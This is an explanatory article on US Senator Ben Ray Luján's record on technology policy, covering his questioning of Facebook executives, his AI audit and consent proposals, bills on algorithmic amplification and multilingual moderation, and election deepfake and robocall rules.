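# Senator Ben Ray Luján on AI accountability, elections and online harms legislation

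## Luján's career, committee posts and early positions on AI

Ben Ray Luján is a Democrat who has represented New Mexico in the US Senate since January 2021. He sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles most bills on communications networks, consumer protection and federal science agencies, and has been the senior Democrat on its communications subcommittee since 2021. From that position he has worked on the software that decides what social media users see, platforms' policing of posts in languages other than English, AI-made election material, the testing of AI systems and the dispute over state AI laws. He sponsored some of the bills on these issues, which means he introduced them and usually led the drafting. He cosponsored others, formally adding his name in support of text that was mostly someone else's work.

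Luján won his first elected post in November 2004, a seat on New Mexico's Public Regulation Commission, which oversaw the state's utilities, including telephone companies. He served from 2005 to 2009 and chaired the commission for three of those years. He then served six terms in the US House of Representatives, from 2009 to 2021, and in the last term he was assistant speaker, a Democratic leadership post. In 2020 he won an open Senate seat, beating the Republican Mark Ronchetti by 51.7% to 45.6%.

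Luján won a second term on November 3, 2026, defeating Larry Marker, who had won the Republican nomination as a write-in candidate, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Ben Lujan wins reelection to U.S. Senate from New Mexico* (2026). *Ben Ray Lujan Cruising to Reelection to U.S. Senate Seat* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that he led 69.4% to 30.6% in an early count on election night. Democrats also won the Senate majority, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). The majority party holds the committee chairs, so Democrats will run the committees from January 2027, but that alone does not determine which post Luján will have.

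### Questions to Mark Zuckerberg, 2018

Luján pressed technology companies about consent well before he turned to AI. On April 11, 2018, Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data from roughly 87 million accounts. Luján had four minutes to question him, and the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) transcript records the full exchange.

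Luján first asked Zuckerberg about a Facebook search feature that let outsiders scrape profiles, that is, collect details from them automatically and in bulk. He asked whether someone had shown in 2013 how easily this could be done, and answered that someone had. He added that a security researcher had raised the issue again in 2015, and asked why Facebook had waited until the previous week to switch the feature off. Zuckerberg replied that it exposed only what people had made public.

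Luján then asked about people who had never joined Facebook. Zuckerberg confirmed that the company collected data on them "for security purposes", to prevent scraping. Luján called these records "shadow profiles", a term Zuckerberg said he did not recognise. Luján cited reports that Facebook held as many as 29,000 data points on an average user, and asked how many it held on a non-user. Zuckerberg did not know and offered to have his team follow up. Asked whether a person without an account could opt out, he said that anyone could refuse data collection for advertising, but that Facebook still had to recognise visitors who repeatedly accessed its services.

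Finally, Luján said that Facebook's page for people without accounts who wanted their data directed them to the settings of a Facebook account, so they would have to sign up to get their data erased. "We have got to fix that," he told Zuckerberg. Luján got an admission from Zuckerberg but no numbers. His complaint was that Facebook said everyone controlled their own data while collecting it from people who had never agreed to anything.

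### What a subcommittee chair and a ranking member can do

Luján chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Communications, Media, and Broadband while Democrats held the majority. After Republicans took control in January 2025, he became ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on what is now the Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Media. This appears to be the same panel under a new name, since the committee's web page for the *Subcommittee on Communications, Media, and Broadband* lists hearings from 2026.

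A chair decides when the panel meets and on what subject, invites most of the witnesses and presides. A ranking member makes an opening statement, questions witnesses early and leads the minority's preparation, and Senate rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses. Beyond that, a ranking member mostly applies pressure. Recent entries in the Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Press Releases* include a letter demanding answers from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies, and a challenge to an FCC nominee whom his office accused of making false statements. Neither the chair nor the ranking member of the panel can bring a bill to a vote, which happens in the full Commerce Committee, where the Republican Ted Cruz has been chair since 2025 and the Democrat Maria Cantwell ranking member.

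The subcommittee's hearing on July 30, 2026, "Intelligent Networks: Powering Artificial Intelligence and Transforming Communications", shows the division of labour. It covered what AI requires of networks and what it can do for them. The chair, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, said in her opening remarks that the hearing was "not intended to be a referendum on the merits of artificial intelligence" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Fischer Leads Hearing on AI in Communications Networks*, 2026).

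The four witnesses included Jonathan Spalter, head of the broadband trade association USTelecom, who blamed slow permits for construction delays. Bob Everson of the network equipment maker Cisco testified that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can generate up to four and a half times more traffic than a person doing the same job (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Panel Hears Permitting Reform, Fiber Critical to Supporting AI Growth*, 2026). Dan Watermeier of the Nebraska Public Service Commission argued for fiber in rural areas.

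The fourth was Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. His testimony covered much more than cables. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026) called for binding security duties on telephone carriers and mandatory government testing of AI models before release. It also described emergency call centres that use AI to identify a caller's language in seconds, a task that can take staff minutes.

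*Ranking Member Luján Leads Telecommunications and Media Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, his office's account of the day, lists his subjects as AI's role in building out broadband, keeping networks running, defending against cyberattacks and managing traffic. Reporters picked up his question about broadband funding. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) is a $42.5 billion federal fund for extending internet service, and the government had changed its rules, moving money from fiber to other technologies. "What good is permitting reform if the money is taken away from you?" Luján asked, as quoted in Fierce Network's *America’s AI future depends on fiber, permitting reform, telecom execs tell Congress*. Spalter answered that companies would keep building with a mix of public and private funds, which did not fully address the question. The changes had left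 more than $20 billion unspent, with no rules yet for using it.

Luján supported faster permits. In February 2026 he had called permitting reform vital to the expansion of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Ben Ray Luján Expressed Frustration, Dedication to Federal Permitting Reform* (2026). Spalter asked Congress to pass three bills, including the Accelerating Broadband Permits Act, which Luján's office describes as his and the Senate has passed. Luján objected to treating permits as the main obstacle, but he could press that objection only within an agenda that Fischer had chosen.

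### The 2023 letter on AI audits

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, also advises the president on communications policy. In 2023 it asked for public comments on how to hold AI systems accountable, for instance through audits and certifications. Luján, then the subcommittee's chair, sent his comments to NTIA's administrator, Alan Davidson. The Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján published them in full in *Amid Growing Concerns Over AI, Luján Pushes NTIA*. They are the most complete early statement of what he wanted from AI regulation.

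Luján put language first, writing that any audit or certification should require that an AI system "performs consistently across languages", and that developers and auditors should check this before a model goes on sale. He calls this goal language equity. He reasoned that large language models learn from text, and some languages have far less good text available, so a model will "likely" work worse in those languages. He cited no measurements of this gap. Immigrant communities, he argued, would then meet more misinformation, scams and fraud. He pointed to the LISTOS Act, legislation he had already introduced on the subject.

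He asked for audit questions about crediting and paying artists both when their work is used to train a model and when a model produces output "in the style of" an artist. Such output may compete with the artist's work or imitate their voice or likeness even when it copies no particular piece. He thought existing copyright protections should apply too, but clearly did not think they were enough.

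Luján's requests on consumer protection dealt with systems that generate text, images or sound. He wanted auditors to ask what a developer does to stop users from producing false material about elections, civil rights or public health, from harassing people, and from cloning voices. They should also ask whether the developer puts watermarks, or embedded signals of AI origin, in the system's output, and whether its terms of use prohibit such abuses and can be enforced. He did not ask the NTIA to make watermarks compulsory.

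He was more demanding on privacy. He wanted developers to detect and mask sensitive personal data in training sets and in what users later type into a chatbot. He also wanted to require them to honour a "right to be forgotten", with a way for people to request the deletion of their data and verify that it had happened. A company can delete a record from a dataset, but a model already trained on that record may retain traces of it, and outsiders have little means of checking.

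The letter bound nobody, and the NTIA has no general power to regulate AI companies. For enforceable duties Luján needed a statute.

### The AI CONSENT Act and how a bill proceeds

On March 19, 2024, Peter Welch, a Democratic senator from Vermont, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Consumer Opt-in, Notification, Standards, and Ethical Norms for Training Act, S. 3975, which took up the privacy part of that agenda. LegiScan's *AI CONSENT Act* (2024) lists Welch as the sponsor and Luján as the only cosponsor, though Luján's office put his name first in its announcement, *Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers’ Consent*.

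The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *AI CONSENT Act* (2024), would have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, one year to write regulations. Under these a company could not use a person's data to train an AI system, or sell or transfer it for that purpose, without first explaining the use clearly and obtaining "express informed consent". This is an opt-in rule: a person who does nothing has refused. The conditions were strict:

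- Companies would have to ask for consent separately from their terms of service, and could not infer it from someone closing a window.
- Refusing could take no more steps than accepting, and the option to refuse had to be at least as prominent.
- A company could not withhold or reduce a service because a user refused.
- A user could withdraw consent at any time, and the company would then have to remove that person's data from its training datasets.

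The bill would have required companies to remove protected data from their datasets, but not to retrain or withdraw models that had already learned from it. It protected only information that a company collected while a person was using its own products or services. It would not have covered personal details that an AI developer scraped from other people's websites, a practice Luján had complained about in his letter to the NTIA. The bill offered little to many of the people he had spoken up for in 2018, those with no relationship to the company.

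Breaking the regulations would have counted as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the FTC can punish with civil penalties. The bill gave individuals no right to sue and left stronger state laws in place.

Another section ordered the FTC to study de-identification, the removal of details that link data to a person, and to report within a year on whether any reasonable technical measure could rule out re-identification. The study mattered because de-identified data would not need consent. If AI tools can work out whose data it was, that exemption becomes a way around the consent rule.

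People who see consent notices all day stop reading them, and a click made to clear the screen is hardly informed consent. In a one-page summary, Welch (2024), in *The “AI CONSENT Act”*, noted that the FTC would have to consider "consumer fatigue", and the bill would also require the agency to minimise its effect. That mostly leaves the problem to the regulator. The opt-in default is a better answer because it keeps the data of a tired user who ignores the notice out of training, though it doesn't protect a user who clicks "accept" by reflex.

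Two advocacy groups, the National Consumers League and Public Citizen, endorsed the bill. There was no general federal privacy law for it to build on, although federal laws cover health records and young children's data, among other things. Axios (2024), which first reported the story, overstated the gap when it wrote that the country had "no federal privacy protections in place".

The Senate referred the AI CONSENT Act to the Commerce Committee on the day Welch introduced it. The committee could have held hearings, amended the bill and voted on whether to send it to the full Senate, but Congress Docket's *AI CONSENT Act* (2024) lists no later action. The committee never voted on the bill, even though Luján was in the majority and chaired one of its subcommittees. Like all unpassed bills, it lapsed at the end of the two-year Congress, in January 2025.

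### Section 230

While the AI CONSENT Act dealt with what companies take from their users, bills about what platforms show users must account for Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It generally protects an online platform from being treated as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a defamatory claim about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the author but usually not the website, even if the website left the post up. A companion provision protects platforms that remove material in good faith. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. The law is less clear on algorithmic amplification, in which a platform's software shows a post to more people than would otherwise see it, often because it predicts that they will react. Courts have to decide whether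 a lawsuit over the platform's choice to spread a post still treats the platform as the publisher of someone else's words. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 without settling this question.

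## Bills and hearings on platform algorithms and non-English content

### The Health Misinformation Act

Two years before *Gonzalez*, Luján backed a bill that would have settled the amplification question for one kind of post. On July 22, 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Health Misinformation Act, S. 2448, with Luján as cosponsor. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Health Misinformation Act of 2021* (2021), the law would have treated a platform as the publisher of a user's post if three conditions held:

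1. The federal health secretary had declared a public health emergency, and it was still in force when the user made the post.
2. The post counted as health misinformation. The bill did not define the term, but gave the secretary 30 days after enactment to issue guidance on its meaning.
3. The platform promoted the post through an algorithm, and did not do so through a "neutral mechanism" such as chronological order.

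Suppose that in August 2021 someone posts the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, and that the guidance covers it. One platform shows people posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The author's followers see the claim until newer posts push it down, and the platform keeps its immunity. Another platform ranks posts by how likely each user is to comment or share. Its software predicts a lot of angry replies and puts the claim at the top of feeds for days, including those of people who have never heard of the author. That platform loses its immunity for the claim. If someone posted the claim again after the emergency ended, both platforms would be immune.

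The bill gave chronological order as its only example of neutrality, so courts would have had to decide whether a list of the most-shared posts was also neutral. It had no exemption for small websites or search results.

Even without the Section 230 defence, a plaintiff would have needed a valid claim against the platform. Someone who skipped the vaccine and fell ill would have had to show that the platform owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the post caused the illness. American courts rarely impose such a duty on publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because its publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A doctor falsely accused in a post of killing patients would have had a much better case, for defamation.

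The main constitutional objection is that the First Amendment protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. The bill banned no speech, and its defenders could say that Congress may withdraw an immunity it chose to grant. But platforms facing lawsuits over one category of speech would have had good reason to remove doubtful claims, including true ones.

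Critics also objected to the definition. SiliconANGLE's *New bill aims to remove legal protections social media companies have* (2021) called "health misinformation" a vague term. A week earlier, the health department had described it as information that is "false, inaccurate, or misleading according to the best available evidence", as The Daily Signal's *Democrats’ Bill Would Hold Facebook, Other Social Media Liable for ‘Health Misinformation’* reported. Both the best available evidence and the officials who assess it change. Early in 2020, federal health officials advised the public against wearing masks, then reversed that advice in April. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary. If the bill had passed, he would have had authority over the guidance during any later emergency, which is a strong argument against giving that authority to a political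 appointee.

The sponsors argued that platforms were helping to spread false claims as well as hosting them. In the bill's findings, they blamed designs that reward engagement over accuracy and algorithms that show people more of what they have already seen. They cited one study that traced as much as 65% of online misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines to 12 people, and another in which brief exposure to such misinformation made people less willing to be vaccinated. If a few accounts did produce most of the material, its reach depended heavily on how platforms handled it. The bill lapsed on January 3, 2023, when that Congress adjourned, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

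### The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act

Luján introduced the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, S. 3029, on October 20, 2021. The bill dealt with amplification and did not require anyone to define falsehood. Two House Democrats, Tom Malinowski and Anna Eshoo, had first introduced the proposal in 2020. Malinowski welcomed Luján as its "Senate champion" in *Luján Introduces Legislation to Hold Tech Platforms Accountable for Algorithmic Promotion*, from the senator's office.

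The U.S. Senate's *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021) would have removed platforms' Section 230 protection against three kinds of civil claim. Two come from laws Congress passed after the Civil War and cover people who conspire to interfere with others' civil rights, and people who know of such a conspiracy and could help prevent it but do not. The third is for injuries from international terrorism. A platform would have lost protection only if it had used an algorithm to rank, recommend or otherwise alter the delivery of information "directly relevant to the claim".

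A platform would not have lost its immunity under this bill for the false vaccine post, however widely its software spread the post. It could plausibly have lost immunity if it had recommended a group to users and the group's members had then planned an attack on voters. The victims could have sued the platform, but they would have had to prove that it knew of the plan.

The exemptions were broad:

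- Rankings that a reasonable user could understand at a glance kept their protection, including those by date, alphabet, user rating or number of views.
- So did results for which a user had specifically searched.
- Web hosting, data storage, cybersecurity and similar services were exempt when they served other online services.
- A company was exempt if it had 10 million or fewer monthly users in at least three of the previous 12 months. The bill therefore applied only to companies that had exceeded 10 million in at least ten of them.

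The Supreme Court later showed that the terrorism provision in Luján's bill might have achieved little. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided on the same day as *Gonzalez*, it ruled unanimously that platforms had not aided an Islamic State attack by hosting the group's posts and recommending them to users. The court relied on the anti-terrorism law itself, so the platforms did not need the Section 230 defence that the bill would have removed.

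S. 3029 had two cosponsors, both Democrats. The Lobby News' *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee. The House version also died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act*. Both bills lapsed in January 2023.

### The Facebook hearings of 2021

On September 30, 2021, three weeks before he introduced S. 3029, Luján questioned Facebook's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, about the company's own research. Davis was testifying before a Commerce subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, after The Wall Street Journal had reported on internal studies of teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owns.

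According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Luján asked whether Facebook had research indicating that Instagram harmed teenagers, particularly girls' body image. Davis replied that among teenagers struggling with the problems in the study, more found Instagram helpful than harmful. She said this was true of 11 of the 12 problems for girls and all 12 for boys. The exception for girls was body image, as Facebook had acknowledged days earlier, so her answer avoided the issue he had raised.

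He then asked whether Facebook would release the underlying data, without personal details, for independent analysis. "We are looking to release more of that research," Davis said. Luján said that sounded like a yes and invited her to correct him. When she began to qualify her answer, he said it sounded like a no.

Luján returned to data about people without accounts, the subject of his 2018 exchange with Zuckerberg, and asked whether Facebook collected identifiable information on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Davis said that, as she understood it, the company did not, because it did not allow them on its apps. He also asked whether Facebook had ever tested if a change to its platform made users more likely to post violent or hateful language. She said this was outside her expertise. When he asked whether Facebook had ever gone ahead with a change it knew could harm users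 because the change would bring growth or revenue, Davis answered, "That has not been my experience at all."

On October 5 he put several of the same questions to Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of internal documents. According to the U.S. Senate transcript of the hearing, Haugen confirmed that the company had extensive research on how its products affected teenagers. She also said it had studied children under 13, who were on the platform "in far greater numbers than anyone is aware".

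Haugen said Facebook could have required people to open a link before resharing it, which would have reduced misinformation but slightly slowed the company's growth. Instead, she said, it had prioritized reshared posts, which made up 35% of what people saw in some countries. Luján asked whether such decisions came from Zuckerberg. Haugen said briefing notes showed that he chose the company's engagement measures over changes that would have significantly reduced misinformation and hate speech.

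Facebook replied within minutes of Haugen's testimony. It said that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question, Good Morning America reported. Haugen had told senators that she did not work on teenagers' mental health. That limits what she could say from experience about Instagram and teenagers, but her answers to Luján rested largely on documents, whose contents do not depend on her career at Facebook.

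Haugen also made an argument for the bill Luján was about to introduce. She told another senator that companies have less control over what users write but "one hundred percent control over their algorithms", and urged Congress to remove Section 230 protection from decisions about algorithms.

On December 9, Luján chaired a hearing to consider legislation on platforms that use technology to manipulate what users experience, according to the notice in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2021). In his opening statement, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023), he called for transparency, stronger oversight, users' control over their data and accountability for harm. He promoted S. 3029 as a way to achieve that accountability. One witness, Rose Jackson of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, commended the bill for addressing how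 platforms work rather than particular content.

Dean Eckles, a marketing professor at MIT, gave testimony that was less favorable to S. 3029. He had studied groups that pushed topics up Twitter's trending list, and said they succeeded partly because the ranking was "so simple and so transparent". He wanted some algorithms to become more complex to account for coordinated campaigns. S. 3029 would have exempted simple popularity rankings of this kind, so a platform that adopted one to avoid lawsuits might have become easier to manipulate. Eckles disclosed that he was a consultant to Twitter and that Facebook had funded some of his research.

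### Spanish-language misinformation

Haugen also testified that Facebook had admitted that ranking by engagement was dangerous without safety systems, but had not introduced those systems in most of the world's languages. She said that Ethiopia had 100 million people and six languages, and that the systems worked in two of those languages.

Luján had been asking Facebook about this since the summer. On July 29, 2021, he, Klobuchar and Representative Tony Cárdenas of California led 23 colleagues in writing to Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. They cited reports of Spanish-language posts promoting human smuggling, vaccine hoaxes and false election claims. The letter to Facebook, which appears in *Luján, Klobuchar, Cárdenas Lead Colleagues Urging Tech CEOs to Combat Spanish-Language Disinformation*, from Senator Ben Ray Luján's office, asked for:

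- the five languages that its US users encountered most, and the share of users who saw each one weekly;
- the number of moderators for each language, with their employment status, country and median hourly pay;
- whether moderators read posts in the original language or in machine translation;
- evidence that its detection software worked similarly well across languages, such as precision and recall.

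Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software flags. If recall were 90% in English and 45% in Spanish, the software would miss 10% of violations in English and 55% in Spanish. Without these figures for each language, outsiders can't tell whether Spanish speakers get equal protection.

Facebook (2021) replied on August 26. It answered the question about languages with "We are unable to provide this information at this time." It said it had about 15,000 content reviewers at more than 20 sites, but did not break that number down by language or say what the reviewers were paid. It also did not say how many posts it translated before review. It reported removing 26.9 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2020, up from 22.1 million the quarter before, and credited software that had improved in widely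 spoken languages such as Spanish and Arabic. Removals can rise because software improves or because people post more hate speech, and a worldwide total can't show how Spanish compares with English. Facebook referred the lawmakers to this same answer when they asked for precision and recall.

Luján's office appears to have published only Facebook's reply to the July letters. When Axios approached YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Twitter for *The Spanish-language misinformation crisis* (2022), all four defended their work on Spanish-language misinformation. But Jacobo Licona, a disinformation researcher at Equis Labs, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Latinx Files* (2021) that Facebook had "not been transparent at all".

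Luján and his colleagues wrote again in April 2022, asking Meta, formerly Facebook, about Russian state media. RT en Español had more than 18 million Facebook followers, and Meta had banned RT in the European Union but not in North America, according to *Luján, Menendez, Klobuchar, Cárdenas Urge Meta to Combat Russian Media Spanish-Language Disinformation*, from Luján's office. The lawmakers also complained that Facebook had not directly answered the July questions, and asked whether any technical barrier prevented it from publishing its figures by language.

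In November 2022, Luján, Menendez and Cárdenas wrote to YouTube about false Spanish-language claims before that month's midterm elections. YouTube had said that more than 20,000 employees reviewed and removed misinformation, and the lawmakers asked how many of them handled Spanish (*Cárdenas, Menendez, Luján Call Out YouTube for Lack of Action*, from Senator Ben Ray Luján's office). They set a deadline of November 21, almost two weeks after election day. Later that month, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter and cut its contractors, they and their colleagues asked the company how many moderators it had in each language before and after the cuts (*Luján, Menendez, Cárdenas Lead Colleagues Urging Twitter to Maintain Protections*, from Luján's office).

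The extent of the damage this material did is harder to establish. Axios' *Lawmakers urge Meta to curb Russian disinformation in Spanish* (2022) cited a Nielsen report in which 28% of the content on the news sites Latinos visited most had been flagged as biased, conspiracy-based or pseudoscientific. The category is broad, since biased news need not be false. Axios also reported researchers' view that disinformation played a significant role in some Latinos' votes for Donald Trump in 2020. Exposure to disinformation can't show that on its own, because people also seek out stories that fit their existing views.

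### The LISTOS Act

Luján then tried to turn the unanswered questions into legal duties. He introduced the Language-Inclusive Support and Transparency for Online Services Act, or LISTOS Act, as S. 1801 on June 1, 2023, and Cárdenas introduced a House version four days later. LegiScan's *LISTOS Act* (2023) shows that the Senate bill had four Democratic cosponsors and did not advance beyond referral to the Commerce Committee. It lapsed in January 2025, and Luján reintroduced it as S. 3540 on December 17, 2025, with Democrats Ron Wyden, Alex Padilla and Mazie Hirono.

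The U.S. Senate's *LISTOS Act of 2025* would apply to social networks, search engines and similar services with at least 10 million monthly U.S. users in three or more of the past 12 months. These services would have to keep their methods of finding and removing illegal or rule-breaking content "reasonably consistent" across the languages in which they make money. The duty would not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, or to a language with fewer than 100,000 U.S. users for most of the year. Regulators could not use it to demand a decision on any particular post or type of content.

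Platforms would also have to publish an annual report covering the number of moderators by country and language, their training and mental health support, the share of posts they reviewed in the original language, and removals, response times and revenue for each language. The report would include most of the information Facebook declined to provide in 2021, but not moderators' pay. Tools for reporting posts would have to work in every language in which the service is available.

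The FTC would write the detailed rules and enforce the act. State attorneys general could sue over inconsistent enforcement or missing tools, but not over a poor report.

The bill has two main weaknesses. It would require platforms to disclose the performance measures they monitor across languages, but it does not clearly require them to measure precision or recall, though the FTC could ask for more. Consistency also does not guarantee protection, because a company could comply by moderating less in English. A platform that dropped fact-checking in every language, for example, would be consistent. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

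The act would also do less about AI than its publicity suggests. In *Luján Reintroduces Legislation to Increase Multilingual Content Moderation Enforcement and Transparency*, Senator Ben Ray Luján's office presented it as a way to improve multilingual large language models. The bill mentions these models only in a section creating an advisory group that would recommend good practice to the FTC. Its binding duties concern platforms' moderation and would not make a chatbot developer show that its model performs equally well in Spanish, as Luján had urged in his 2023 letter on AI audits.

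With the 2025 bill, his office relied on supporters' accounts of a double standard and offered no new measurements of how far moderation or language models still lag in other languages. The 2023 version would have funded some of the missing research through the US Agency for International Development, according to *Luján Introduces Legislation to Increase Multilingual Content Moderation Enforcement and Transparency*, from Senator Ben Ray Luján's office. The Trump administration closed that agency in 2025, and the new bill has no such funding. The annual reports would now have to supply the evidence, so the gap in what platforms must measure is more serious.

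As of September 2026, LegiScan listed no action on Luján's LISTOS Act of 2025 (S. 3540) after the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

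## Election deepfakes, robocalls and the dispute over state AI laws

### Letters to the FEC and the FCC

Luján's work on false election claims also covers deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video of something that did not happen, made or altered with AI. He does not appear to have sponsored a bill on deepfakes in elections, but he has pressed the FCC and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, to use laws they already enforce.

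On May 16, 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to confirm that a campaign breaks the law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" if it runs a deceptive deepfake. The law forbids candidates and their agents to pretend to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. According to FEC commissioner Sean Cooksey, Public Citizen particularly feared that a "blockbuster deepfake video" would go viral just before election day, when voters would have no way to find out that it was false.

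The FEC declined on June 22 to ask for public comment. In July, Luján, Klobuchar and Adam Schiff, then a California congressman, led a letter urging it to reconsider (*Luján, Schiff, Klobuchar Lead Bicameral Letter Urging FEC to Reconsider AI Decision*, Senator Ben Ray Luján's office). In August the FEC voted unanimously to advance an amended petition, and Luján responded that "safeguards are needed as AI capabilities advance", The Hill reported. In a later comment to the agency, Schiff, Luján and Klobuchar also asked it to require disclaimers on campaign ads containing AI-generated material. This was a much larger request, because a law against fraud does not obviously allow the FEC to require labels on honest ads.

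In September 2024 the FEC decided against a new rule, but said the existing law applied whatever technology a campaign used. It had accepted the legal point Luján and his colleagues made, but did not require the disclaimers they wanted. The law still did not cover someone who made a deepfake independently of any candidate.

That same month Luján led seven other senators in backing an FCC proposal to require disclosure of AI-generated content in political ads on radio and television. In their letter, reproduced in his office's *Luján, Colleagues Urge the FCC to Require Disclosure* (2024), the senators asked for on-air and written notices. They wanted the rule to cover ads about issues as well as candidates, and to exclude basic editing tools. It would apply from 90 days before an election until officials certified the result, though the presidential election was already less than two months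 away.

In his dissent, the Republican FCC commissioner Brendan Carr argued that the agency should show restraint on political speech and stay within its legal authority (Carr, 2024). He also objected that the proposal dealt with "legacy television and radio". The FCC does not regulate online political ads, so a campaign could have run the same ad with a label on television and without one on YouTube. In his letter, Luján asked for equal treatment of everyone under the FCC's jurisdiction, which would not have closed that gap. The FCC never adopted the rule, and Carr became its chair in January 2025.

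### Bans, labels and free speech

Klobuchar has sponsored three bills that would cover online ads in different ways. One, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could ask a court to stop the distribution or award damages. The bill exempts news coverage, satire and parody, according to a summary in the Tech Oversight Project's *Press Releases*.

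The AI Transparency in Elections Act would instead require a disclaimer on political ads substantially generated by AI, with an exception for minor changes such as cropping and colour editing, according to *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (2024), from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would also require a statement, but only where generative AI had produced images or video footage.

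Suppose a campaign runs an ad with a fabricated recording of its opponent admitting to taking bribes. Under the ban, the opponent could go to court to have the ad taken down, while the AI Transparency in Elections Act would let the campaign keep running it if it disclosed the use of AI. If the ad instead used an AI-generated image of an imaginary city in ruins, with no candidate shown, the ban would not apply, but the Act would still require a label.

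Luján's letters show that he supports labels. They do not show that he supports a ban, and his name is absent from the sponsor lists of these bills:

- The current version of the ban, S. 1213, had four cosponsors as of June 2026: Josh Hawley, Chris Coons, Susan Collins and Michael Bennet. Legisletter's *S. 1213* (2025) showed the bill still in the Rules Committee.
- Hawley, Coons and Collins were the original cosponsors of the earlier version, according to the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023).
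- LegiScan's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023) lists Cory Booker, Bennet and Peter Welch alongside Klobuchar.
- Klobuchar and the Republican Lisa Murkowski introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act in March 2024. A later statement from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office on her AI legislation names Luján only as a cosponsor of a separate bill on AI accountability.

The Rules Committee approved all three bills in May 2024, though its senior Republican, Deb Fischer, raised concerns about two of them, Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported. On July 31 Klobuchar tried to pass the AI Transparency in Elections Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Fischer did. She compared the bill to failed campaign disclosure bills that she said had imposed "new Federal burdens on the foundational right of Americans to free speech", according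 to the Congressional Record (2024).

In August 2025, John Mendez, a federal judge in California, struck down two of the state's laws on election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The decision strengthened the legal case against such laws. Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, and that the law against distributing such material violated the First Amendment. The plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had posted a parody in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own campaign. California protected parody only if it carried a label, and Mendez had found earlier in the case that a label of the required size would fill the screen.

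Klobuchar's ban exempts parody without requiring a label, so it avoids that defect. Courts would still have to decide which deepfakes were parody, and satirists might stay silent to avoid a lawsuit. Supporters can reply that the ban covers only people who knowingly distribute deceptive material. In *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court justices who protected lies about military honours also accepted that governments may punish fraud and some forms of impersonation. Klobuchar made a simpler case for labels on the Senate floor in September 2024, arguing that voters should be able to tell whether they are seeing the real candidate and that states had already required labels (Congressional Record (2024)). Labels are easier to defend in court because they still allow the speaker to speak, but they are also easier to evade, since someone willing to fake a candidate's words is unlikely to label the fake.

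### The 2023 robocall hearing

Luján was more active on AI voices in phone calls. On October 24, 2023, he chaired a subcommittee hearing on robocalls, automated calls that usually play a recorded or artificial voice. In his opening statement, he warned that callers were using generative AI to impersonate real people, including "loved ones in distress". He entered into the record the testimony of Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother whom scammers had called with an imitation of her daughter's voice. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Americans from Robocalls* (2025), he said Americans lost an estimated $39 billion to phone scams in 2022.

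Luján also asked how AI could help. Telephone companies must file plans for preventing illegal robocalls, and one had submitted a blank page. Mike Rudolph of YouMail, a company that blocks scam calls, suggested using a large language model to read the filings and throw out the useless ones.

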